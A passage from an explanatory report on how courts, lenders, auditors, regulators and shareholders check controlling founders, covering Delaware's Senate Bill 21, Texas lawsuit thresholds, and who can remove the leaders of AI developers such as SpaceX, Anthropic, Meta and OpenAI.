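| Meta share plan | A lawsuit and an approaching trial | About 17 months from proposal to withdrawal | Majority of votes |
| Meta privacy | A trial | About seven years from suit to settlement | Majority of votes |
| WeWork | Investors and lenders | About six weeks from the listing plans to resignation | Much-reduced votes |

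The two fastest outcomes came at Adelphia and WeWork, which both urgently needed money. The controller's votes would have been worth little if the company had collapsed, and outsiders did not have to win an election to refuse it cash. Aran and colleagues suggest that controllers are less secure when a company needs new finance, and both cases fit this. But Adelphia's lenders were a poor source of early warning, because the family had deceived them too. The lenders had provided billions of dollars before the hidden debt came to light.

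Auditors had similar leverage. A company that cannot produce certified accounts may breach its loan agreements and lose its stock market listing, whatever its controller wants. Adelphia's auditor, Deloitte, did not complete its audit for 2001, and the company's failure to deliver financial statements was one reason lenders declared defaults. At Hollinger, KPMG's warning added to the pressure on Black to sign the November agreement. Both auditors, however, had worked for the companies during the misconduct.

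Courts could overrule a controller, but only after someone brought a case. At Hollinger, the judge acted quickly because an independent committee had already gathered evidence and Black was about to sell control. At CBS, the judge would not intervene merely because a controller might misuse her votes. Criminal prosecution came too late to protect Adelphia's shareholders, since the arrests followed the bankruptcy. The threat of an investigation helped earlier at Hollinger, where Black was willing to make concessions to avoid one.

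Outside shareholders could not vote out any of these controllers, but they had some influence in other ways. Tweedy Browne's letter started the Hollinger inquiry, and shareholder lawsuits put pressure on Meta. Independent directors had little power on their own. At CBS, all 11 directors without ties to National Amusements voted to dilute National Amusements' voting power but could not do so. Hollinger's committee succeeded because Black could not dismiss the judges and regulators who supported it.

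### What the cases cannot show

These companies are well documented because something went badly wrong, so their cases can't show how often controllers abuse their power. If three of 300 controlled companies and 30 of 3,000 other companies committed a major fraud, the rate would be 1% in both groups, but someone who read only about the three controlled companies could conclude that founder control was the cause. Enron and WorldCom, which committed two of the largest accounting frauds of the same period, had no founder with super-voting shares.

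Campaigners' collections of cases have the same weakness. Sullivan, Goon and colleagues wrote *Undermining the Shareholder Voice* for an investor coalition that opposes unequal votes. For their ten case studies, they chose recent controversies at dual-class companies, including Meta, Snap and Paramount Global. A fair comparison would also need similar controversies at companies with equal votes, and dual-class companies where nothing went wrong.

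The public record omits misconduct that nobody exposed, so it can also make controllers look easier to stop than they are. The durations in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how long misconduct usually lasts at controlled companies.

Much of the evidence also comes from one side. The court's account of the CBS dispute relied largely on the directors' complaint, and Shari Redstone did not submit a sworn statement. Hollinger's committee wrote its report while suing the people it accused. The Adelphia convictions and the Hollinger judgments are much stronger evidence, because the defendants could contest the claims before a jury or judge.

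The two clearest cases of misconduct are also more than 20 years old, and the law has changed since. Timothy Rigas could not chair the audit committee of a US-listed company today while serving as its chief financial officer. Reforms after Enron and Adelphia generally require every member of that committee to be independent, even at a controlled company.

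## Courts, exchanges and investors as remaining checks on a controller

The judges and regulators who stopped Conrad Black at Hollinger were enforcing rules he could not change. Since 2023, the SEC, the company that compiles the S&P 500, and lawmakers in Delaware and Texas have all relaxed rules that restrained controllers or discouraged unequal voting rights.

### When a controller must prove that a deal is fair

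Delaware courts normally defer to a company's directors. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that they acted faithfully and does not ask whether their decision was wise. Controllers may also vote their shares in their own interest, so founders normally do not breach any duty by re-electing the board that keeps them in office.

The courts are much stricter when a controller makes a deal with the company, or gets a benefit from the company that other shareholders do not share. By default, the controller must prove that the deal was entirely fair, both in its price and in how the company agreed to it. Courts use this test to enforce the controller's fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty to the company and its other shareholders. The test limits self-dealing but does little about a founder who stays too long or backs a bad idea.

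Suppose a founder with 60% of the votes sells a private business to the listed company for $500 million. Because the founder also chose the directors acting for the company, a court hearing a shareholder suit would ask whether the business was worth $500 million and whether anyone had really bargained for the company. Both questions depend on disputed facts, so judges often cannot dismiss such suits before trial. Even a founder who charged a fair price may settle to avoid the expense of a trial.

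Companies imitate a negotiation between strangers by having a committee of independent directors bargain with the controller or by letting the outside shareholders vote on the deal. As the Delaware Supreme Court recounted in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), by 1994 either approval shifted the burden of proof to the shareholders who sued, who had to show that the deal was unfair. In 2014, in a case about a controller who bought out the other shareholders, the court ruled that both approvals together would bring back the business judgment rule. The controller had to accept both conditions before discussing the price, and so could not offer a shareholder vote later in exchange for a better price. In 2024, in a case about the dating company Match Group, the court ruled that every deal that gives a controller a special benefit needs both approvals to qualify for the business judgment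 rule.

### What Senate Bill 21 changed

Delaware's legislature overturned the Match ruling with Senate Bill 21, signed in March 2025. The law lets a controller rely on either approval alone, except when buying out the other shareholders.

| Who approved the deal | After the Match ruling | Since Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither independent directors nor outside shareholders | Controller must prove that it was fair | Controller escapes liability only if it was fair |
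| One of the two | Shareholders who sue must prove that it was unfair | Court cannot award damages or block the deal |
| Both | Court defers to the directors | Court cannot award damages or block the deal |

The approvals are also easier to obtain. A committee needs only two members, and the board decides whether they are disinterested. Under the Match ruling, every member had to be independent. Now, if a judge finds that two members of a five-person committee had conflicts, the committee's approval still counts as long as two of the other three voted for the deal. At a listed company, the law presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules, although shareholders can try to prove otherwise. A judge can still reject an approval if the committee did not know the material facts, acted in bad faith or was grossly negligent, or if the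 outside shareholders' vote was uninformed or coerced.

The law also defines a controller more narrowly. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose a majority of the board now counts as a controller only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have enough authority over the business to give them equivalent power. Another change limits shareholders' access to company records, which they often need to find evidence before they sue.

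Delaware had good reason to please controllers. Corporate taxes and fees supply nearly a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2025), and Meta and Dropbox had said they might leave. Insurance Journal (2025) described the bill as an attempt to keep leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg from moving their companies out of state. Kahan and Rock (2026), in *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking*, argue that the rise of dual-class companies disrupted the state's traditional way of making law, because these companies can credibly threaten to leave. A controller with a majority of the votes can usually approve the move alone, whereas managers of a widely held company must persuade its shareholders.

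The Delaware legislature had already overruled the courts once, in 2024. Crowe's *Misalignment Under the Radar* describes how the Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that gave Ken Moelis, the founder of an investment bank, a veto over 18 kinds of board decision. Three months later, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the state passed a law allowing such agreements.

Senate Bill 21 has since survived a constitutional challenge. A shareholder of Clearway Energy alleged that the company had overpaid its majority owner for an asset linked to a wind project in Idaho. The deal closed at $117 million after a committee of directors approved it, without a vote of outside shareholders. The shareholder argued that the legislature could not limit the Court of Chancery's power to remedy breaches of fiduciary duty, or cancel claims over deals that predated the law. In February 2026, the Delaware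 Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these cases and decides whether an approval meets the law's conditions. The Supreme Court was not asked to decide whether Clearway had paid a fair price.

### How share prices reacted

Senate Bill 21 could help outside shareholders by saving companies the cost of weak lawsuits, or hurt them by letting controllers take more. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compares the share returns of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest US companies incorporated elsewhere. Around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public, the Delaware companies did 1.4% worse on average, after adjustments for size, profitability, debt and other factors. Khoo and Tallarita estimate the loss at about $700 billion.

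The losses were larger where one holder had more power. Returns were 0.25 points lower for each additional ten percentage points of votes held by the largest holder, so a company with a 60% holder would have done about one point worse than one with a 20% holder. Dual-class companies did 2.3 points worse than other Delaware companies. Share prices had hardly reacted to the Match ruling, which suggests that investors were comfortable with the requirement for both approvals. Khoo and Tallarita report that actively managed funds also cut their holdings of Delaware companies, relative to index funds, after the announcement.

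Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, reached a different result in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They found no difference in share-price performance between Delaware and other companies in the S&P 500 from the bill's introduction to its signing, and none between dual-class and other Delaware companies. Their analysis, which they call simple, does not adjust for company size or industry. It also covers more than five weeks, long enough for ordinary price movements to hide an effect of one or two percent.

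Khoo and Tallarita's method also has a weakness, because every Delaware company received the news on the same day. Anything else that hurt the kind of company that incorporates there that day would look like an effect of the bill. The pattern across voting blocks makes coincidence less likely but does not rule it out, because dual-class companies also tend to be in particular industries. Khoo and Tallarita's evidence that investors disliked the bill is stronger than their dollar estimate, because the largest companies account for most of the $700 billion and Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff found no effect at those companies.

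*What are the costs of weakening shareholder primacy* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) found that a Nevada law that weakened the priority of shareholders' interests reduced the value of affected companies by more than 4%. This supports Khoo and Tallarita's findings only indirectly, because the law did not specifically concern controllers.

### Control without super-voting shares at Tesla

When Tesla's board granted Elon Musk a pay package in January 2018, he owned 21.9% of the company and had no super-voting shares. The package had 12 parts, each an option on 1% of Tesla's shares. To earn all 12, Musk had to raise the company's market value from about $50 billion to $650 billion and meet revenue or profit targets. The package could be worth up to $55.8 billion, 250 times the median package at comparable companies.

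In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), a shareholder's derivative suit over Musk's pay package at Tesla, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick ruled after a trial that Musk had controlled the company for the purposes of that deal. He was chair and chief executive, was widely regarded as indispensable, and had close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him. The chair of the pay committee had known him for 15 years, another director regularly went on holiday with his family, and the company's top lawyer had handled his divorce. Musk proposed the size of the package and set the timetable. The committee chair testified, "We were not on different sides of things."

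Because Musk was a controller, the defendants had to prove that the package was fair. They argued that shareholders had given up about 6% of the company in return for $600 billion of growth in its market value. McCormick replied that Musk's existing shares would gain more than $10 billion for every $50 billion of that growth, and that he had no plans to leave. The board had never asked whether it needed to pay him more. Outside shareholders had approved the package with 73% of the votes cast, but the company had misleadingly told them that key directors were independent. McCormick cancelled the whole package, and refused to restore it after shareholders approved it again in June 2024.

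The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options in December 2025, in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Musk had worked for six years to meet the targets, so cancelling the options could not return both sides to where they had started. The shareholder had asked for no other remedy and received $1 in damages. The justices said they held "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had done anything wrong, and left the question open. As Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, the court therefore neither confirmed nor rejected the finding that Musk was a controller.

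Someone in Musk's position would probably not count as a controller in a new Delaware case, because a 21.9% stake is below the one-third minimum in Senate Bill 21. Studies that compare dual-class companies with single-class ones put Tesla in the single-class group, although a judge found that Musk had dictated his own pay. If many single-class companies have leaders with this kind of influence, the comparisons will understate the effect of founder control.

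### Texas and the price of a lawsuit

After McCormick's ruling, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, which was preparing to compete for Delaware's business. The sponsor of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* said that Texas law had lagged behind Delaware's, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill, which became law in 2025, strengthens the legal presumptions in favour of directors and requires shareholders to plead their cases in more detail. It also restricts shareholders' inspection of company records in connection with some lawsuits, though they can still obtain documents through the lawsuit itself.

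The most important change for controllers lets a company set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit.

| Value of the company | Value of a 3% stake |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $30 million |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $37.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $60 billion |

The last two rows use pre-listing valuations of SpaceX from *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026) and *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026). SpaceX, which also moved from Delaware to Texas, planned to adopt the 3% threshold. A pension fund with $500 billion would have to put 12% of its money into a $2 trillion company to qualify. Even if shareholders could combine their holdings, 600 investors would each need to hold $100 million in shares. Chatman concludes that hardly anyone except Musk and the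 largest institutions could sue a company this size.

Yang and colleagues found that dual-class companies paid executives more and invested less efficiently after 23 states made derivative suits harder to bring. A threshold for suing that almost no shareholder can meet could have a larger effect, but nobody has had time to measure it.

### Arbitration of shareholder claims

The 3% threshold applies only to suits on the company's behalf. Investors misled by a company have their own claims under federal securities law, which they usually bring as a class action. A mandatory arbitration clause sends these claims to a private arbitrator and can also bar investors from bringing them as a group.

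The ban on joint claims matters most when each investor's loss is small. If a false statement costs a million shareholders $2,000 each, few of them would pay for a separate arbitration, but a class action would let one team of lawyers pursue the full $2 billion.

For decades, the SEC was the main obstacle to arbitration clauses. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer block a company's share offering solely because of such a clause. It did not decide whether every such clause is enforceable. Mohsen Manesh wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in January 2026 that Delaware law was the only remaining barrier, which gives a company that wants arbitration another reason to incorporate elsewhere. SpaceX included a clause in its listing plans, and pension fund leaders said that no major US company had ever gone public with one.

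Investors who buy shares in an offering have an especially strong claim if the offering documents are false, but they must show that their shares came from that offering. Once insiders sell their older shares into the same market, that becomes practically impossible to show, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). Insiders usually agree not to sell for 180 days, and the Council objected that SpaceX would let some sell sooner.

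Arbitration clauses and ownership thresholds do not restrict the SEC or criminal prosecutors. As private suits become harder to bring, enforcement depends more on whether public authorities have the staff and the will to act.

### Exchanges, index providers and pension funds

Stock exchanges could set stricter standards, but their rules are loosest for the companies where outside shareholders have the least power. A controlled company may skip the rules that require a majority of independent directors on the board and independent oversight of pay and nominations. It still needs an independent audit committee, but two members of that committee could also serve as the two-person committee that Senate Bill 21 requires. A controller can therefore fill most of the board with allies, and a deal can still survive court review if two disinterested directors approve it in good faith.

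Index providers briefly applied more pressure. In 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices stopped admitting dual-class companies to the S&P 500 and its related indices. Funds that track an index buy whatever is in it, so exclusion reduces demand for a company's shares. When the investment firm Carlyle gave up its dual-class structure in 2019, it told investors that it might now qualify for indices used by funds with more than $7 trillion, as Crowe recounts. This announcement shows that managers cared about the policy, though it does not prove that the policy caused the change.

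S&P Dow Jones lifted the ban in 2023, so a large dual-class company can again count on index funds as buyers. The ban did not cover other ways to separate votes from ownership. Crowe cites a study of 2,100 IPOs between 2000 and 2020 in which 24% of companies had agreements that let certain shareholders appoint directors or veto some decisions. Such an agreement can give its holder similar power without a second class of shares.

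Pension funds have mostly had to rely on persuasion. In May 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and California's largest public pension fund wrote to SpaceX, calling its proposed terms "novel and extreme". In June, the Council of Institutional Investors asked for an independent board, no forced arbitration, and equal voting rights or, failing that, a seven-year sunset on unequal ones. SpaceX listed that month with unequal voting rights.

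The Council of Institutional Investors also publishes a list of directors who approved dual-class structures before a listing. Its members cannot vote these directors out of a controlled company, but they can oppose them at other companies where shareholders have equal votes. This may make some directors more careful, but it is unlikely to worry a founder who sits on no other board.

### Whether investors have agreed to weaker protection

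Bebchuk and Kastiel want stricter rules for companies whose controller owns a small stake, because such a controller can't be dismissed and avoids most of the cost of a bad decision. They discuss tighter limits on conflicted decisions, a required majority of independent directors, and stricter tests of those directors' independence. They reviewed charters and found that a substantial majority of dual-class companies would let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity.

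Senate Bill 21 defines a controller by votes and authority rather than equity. The same two approvals therefore protect a founder with 9% of the equity and one with 60%, even though the founder with 9% has much more to gain from an unfair deal.

The main reply is that nobody has to buy these shares. Chatman argues that US securities law has always let people make bad investments if companies tell them the truth, and that the harder question is why regulators should forbid a bargain that investors knowingly accept. ProMarket also notes that minority investors can avoid controlled companies, though their holdings would then be somewhat less diversified. On this view, competition between states is useful because companies and investors can choose between Delaware, which offers close review by experienced judges, and Texas, which offers predictable rules and fewer lawsuits.

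This reply works best for a new listing. Chatman acknowledges that it is weaker for people who save through index funds, which may have to buy the shares whatever the terms. It fails for many existing shareholders in Delaware companies, who bought when a controller needed both approvals to escape close review. Senate Bill 21 later changed that rule, even for most past deals. Their position resembles that of shareholders in a recapitalisation.

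Competition between states to attract companies is also a weaker check after a company lists. A founder about to sell shares has some reason to choose a state whose law investors trust, because they will pay more for the shares. Eldar and Magnolfi (2025), in *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*, attribute Delaware's success to flexible standards that judges can adapt, which suggests that good law can attract companies. After the listing, however, a majority controller can change the state of incorporation without anyone else's vote. States then have a reason to compete for controllers, even with laws that harm outside shareholders.

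Weaker law may also hurt honest founders. Investors who expect to lose money to a controller charge the company more for capital, according to *What Europe can learn from the law economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026). If they cannot tell honest controllers from dishonest ones, they charge both more, unless the honest ones can commit to stricter terms in their companies' charters.

### Older evidence and newer law

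Most of the evidence on controlled companies comes from a time when shareholders could sue more easily. Masulis and colleagues' tests of pay and acquisitions end in 2003, and Gompers and colleagues' data on value end in 2002. In those years, a Delaware controller who obtained only one of the two approvals could still face a trial over whether a deal was fair. The SEC still made it hard for companies to adopt arbitration clauses, and Texas companies could not require a 3% stake for a derivative suit. If the threat of lawsuits limited how much controllers took for themselves, those studies may understate what a similar controller would take today. However, the requirement for independent audit committees came after most of these data, so not every rule has become weaker.

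The new laws will also make misconduct harder to count. A deal that a court would have called a breach of duty in 2024 may now be lawful because two directors approved it, and a shareholder with less than 3% of the shares may be unable to challenge one that is still unlawful. The number of lawsuits and judgments against controllers could therefore fall even if their behaviour did not improve. To measure changes in behaviour, researchers would have to compare the terms of controllers' deals before and after 2025.

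## Who can remove the leaders of AI developers

As shareholders lose ways to sue a controller, the power to replace one matters more. Who holds that power varies widely among the main AI developers. Elon Musk himself holds it at SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg holds it at Meta. At Anthropic, a trust with no claim on the profits elects most of the board, and at OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

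### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk already controlled both companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten votes each. The two classes vote together on most matters, but Class B holders alone elect a majority of the directors. Musk chooses that majority as long as he has more than half of the Class B votes, and he chooses the other directors as long as he has more than half of all votes.

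SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss the chief executive, Elon Musk, unlike most boards at dual-class companies. Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him as a director, chair or chief executive, Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters in April. Public pension funds complained in a letter that he could lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026). The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the clause "not common" because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

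The clause could matter in a scandal because it prevents SpaceX's directors from removing the company's chair. Hollinger's directors removed Conrad Black as chair while he still had most of the votes, and a court later protected them from his attempt to regain control.

Published figures for Musk's voting power at SpaceX differ because they measure different things. SpaceX's 20 May filing shows him with 12.3% of Class A shares, 93.6% of Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those figures predate the company's sale of new one-vote shares to the public, which would have reduced his percentage of the votes. The 1 June amendment leaves his expected voting power after the offering blank. The pension funds cited 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, but they wrote before the filing became public.

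The May figures also imply that Musk held about half of all Class A and Class B shares, more than the 42% usually reported. One possible reason for the difference is that SEC ownership tables count shares a person could soon acquire by exercising options.

Musk's control of SpaceX has no expiry date. The company told investors that he could continue to control the election and removal of most directors if he kept "a significant portion" of his Class B shares. That portion may be quite small if Class B shares become Class A shares when sold, as they do at most dual-class companies. Other holders had 6.4% of Class B in May. If they kept their shares, Musk could sell about 93% of his own and still have just over half of the remaining Class B shares. He would then own roughly 3% of the company through Class B, but could still choose most of the board and veto his own removal.

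Shareholders who object have few other options. According to To Vima, SpaceX's arbitration clause covers disputes with the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. Shareholders need at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to put a proposal to a vote.

The case for these terms depends largely on Musk. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) write that many investors think so highly of his talents that they see his freedom from constraints as an advantage, but Bebchuk and Kastiel think even his greatest admirers should worry about it. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice "even as their economic stake grows over time" (CII 2026).

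### Anthropic's founder share

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, completed its listing on 20 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
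|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

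The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board and the general shareholder vote elects three, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). So although the founders control most shareholder decisions, they cannot elect most of the board. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, all of it in Class N, and have no say in either election.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control the single Class F share. They include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. Any four of the seven can decide how the share votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

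If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A votes split 70% to 30% in favour. The Class F votes then split the same way, and the proposal passes. Outside shareholders can therefore affect the result only when the founders lack a majority, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count towards the split.

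According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the rule refers to a majority of the continuing founders, so the number needed for control falls as founders leave. If only three were left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the vote.

Lichtenberg reports that Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven have been members for 90 days. It has no fixed end date, so the founders' control could last for decades. After it ends, ordinary shareholders will have most of the influence over the seats that the trust does not fill. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt to replace them.

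The founders' economic stakes are already small and should become much smaller. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion, so each founder owns about 1.4% and all seven together own just under 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with about 0.3% each and 2% together, or slightly less after the listing adds new shares.

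The gap between the founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity would widen from about 40 percentage points to 48, counting only the Class F votes. A founder who gave away that much stock would eventually lose control at most dual-class companies, but Anthropic's founders would keep it because the 50.1% doesn't depend on how many Class A shares they own.

A founder may also keep the voting rights to shares transferred to charity. Two irrevocable proxies let Dario Amodei vote shares that belong to charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

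### Anthropic's trust

The trust is the main formal check on the founders. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, so it could not dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to dismiss him, or replace them with others who would. Four of seven directors would normally be enough to appoint a new chief executive. Amodei could still stay on the board, because the founders control the election of the other three directors.

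In early October, however, only three of the trust's chosen directors were on the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) named them in *Anthropic's corporate structure* as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The three directors made up half of a board of six, so they could not have outvoted the others. The trustees can correct this by filling the vacant seat, although Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement.

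The trustees also choose their own successors by majority vote, and serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. When Anthropic listed, four of the five positions were filled. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) says trustees hold no equity in the company, which removes one reason to put the share price first.

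Before appointing a new trustee, the existing trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, a founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a controlled company. The trust is meant to restrain the founders, but its control also allows one of them to help oversee nominations.

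The security of the trust itself is harder to judge. Before the listing, the charter allowed the trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several share classes agreed. A writer called loops found no way in the charter for other shareholders to override the trust, but suspected that the trust agreement, then secret, contained one. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October.

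Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' share of this power probably comes from Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain protections and which employees lose if they join a competitor. The trust is therefore well protected from outside investors but less protected from the people it may need to restrain. A dispute over Dario Amodei's job could depend on whether the staff supported him.

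Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the trust helps it balance profit with the public good. As a public benefit corporation, it must consider its stated purpose and the people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' financial interests. If the trust's share passed to somebody who did not care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

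Critics disagree about what is wrong with this arrangement. Wise objects that four people can outvote every public shareholder. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop some company decisions. The trust agreement is now public, which weakens the complaint about secrecy, but the trustees have not yet opposed the founders in a serious public dispute.

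Lenders and suppliers could also pressure the leaders, as lenders did at Adelphia and WeWork. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, and some of its financing depends on chip deliveries or revenue targets. It can issue notes to the chip company Broadcom at 9% interest, which rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". But Anthropic is unlikely to need emergency money soon, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from 30 September. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company.

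### Meta and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any board that dismisses him. His control has no time limit and would end only if he sold or gave away enough shares.

Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has two controlling founders. In early 2025, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half the votes, about a quarter each, with a little over a tenth of the equity. If they disagreed about a director, the other shareholders would decide the election, much as Class A holders would if Anthropic's founders were deadlocked.

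Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019, and the chief executive now has no voting control. The board can therefore dismiss the chief executive, and if the directors refuse, the founders can replace them. This makes the chief executive less secure than Zuckerberg or Musk, but outside shareholders still cannot remove the founders from power. The founders' votes also have no fixed expiry date.

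Both companies justify their structure by the founders' long-term vision, which is the usual reason. They also face the usual objection that extra votes make founders less accountable, as Fortune (2026) noted in an article on SpaceX's plans.

### OpenAI's foundation and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, completed a restructuring in October 2025 that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of it at the time, and Microsoft owned about 27%. The foundation has special rights to appoint and remove all the company's directors, so it can control the board without owning most of the equity. The board can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who received no equity in the restructuring.

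OpenAI presents the foundation's control of the company as a way to keep the business tied to its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Critics say the foundation may not be independent enough to do this. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. He had no super-voting shares, but the people who could remove him as a director were mostly his fellow board members.

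An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. These directors of the non-profit had full legal control of the company, but four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was set to return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

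No shareholder outvoted the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board. The employees had no vote either, but they could leave, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Their departure would have left few people to build OpenAI's products, so the directors had to reverse their decision or risk losing most of what the company was worth.

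Altman was therefore hard to remove even though he lacked the votes that protect Musk and Zuckerberg. Studies that compare dual-class companies with others would miss this kind of protection, as they miss Musk's influence over Tesla's board. Losing staff is also a greater risk for an AI developer than for, say, a newspaper group with printing presses and buildings, because much of the developer's value lies in the skills of a few hundred researchers and engineers.

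But the episode is weak evidence that any attempt to remove an AI company's leader would fail. The directors gave employees very little explanation, and many staff expected to gain from a planned sale of their shares. A board that published clear evidence of misconduct might have kept more of their support. It might also have had help from a court or regulator, as Hollinger's directors did. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the board had acted within its powers but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the staff may have had good reason to want to keep him.

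Press reports in October 2025 described early preparations by OpenAI for a stock market listing that might value the company at up to $1 trillion. Selling shares to the public would not necessarily weaken the foundation's power to appoint directors, because that power comes from special rights. Control of the listed company would depend partly on whether it kept those rights, who could amend them, and whether Altman or other executives received shares with extra votes.

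### Alibaba and DeepSeek

China's Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, separates control from ownership without dual-class shares. Every share has one vote, but a group called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate a simple majority of the directors. Its members are mostly senior managers, and they choose new members. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Changing this arrangement takes 95% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting.

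Like Anthropic's trust, Alibaba's partnership chooses its own members and most of the board. But its members are mostly Alibaba managers and must own shares, while Anthropic's trustees hold no equity. The partnership therefore supervises management much less independently. Alibaba says the partnership preserves its culture and mission. The Hong Kong stock exchange rejected the arrangement in 2013 as inconsistent with equal treatment of shareholders, so Alibaba listed in New York the next year.

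DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had a more traditional form of control. Company records in early 2025 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of it, mostly through other entities. Other shareholders could not have voted him out, but he also stood to bear most of any loss.

### The terms side by side

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Votes and equity | What would end the arrangement |
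|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Class B holders only, which means Musk | Musk: 85.1% of votes before the offering, about 42% of equity | Musk no longer having most of the Class B votes |
| Anthropic | Trust elects four directors, general vote elects three | The board | Seven founders: 50.1% of votes through Class F, just under 10% of equity, about 2% after their pledges | For Class F, fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no expiry date |
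| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg: about 61% of votes, 13% of equity | Zuckerberg giving up enough shares |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which they can replace together | Both founders: just over half the votes, a little over a tenth of equity in early 2025 | The founders giving up enough shares |
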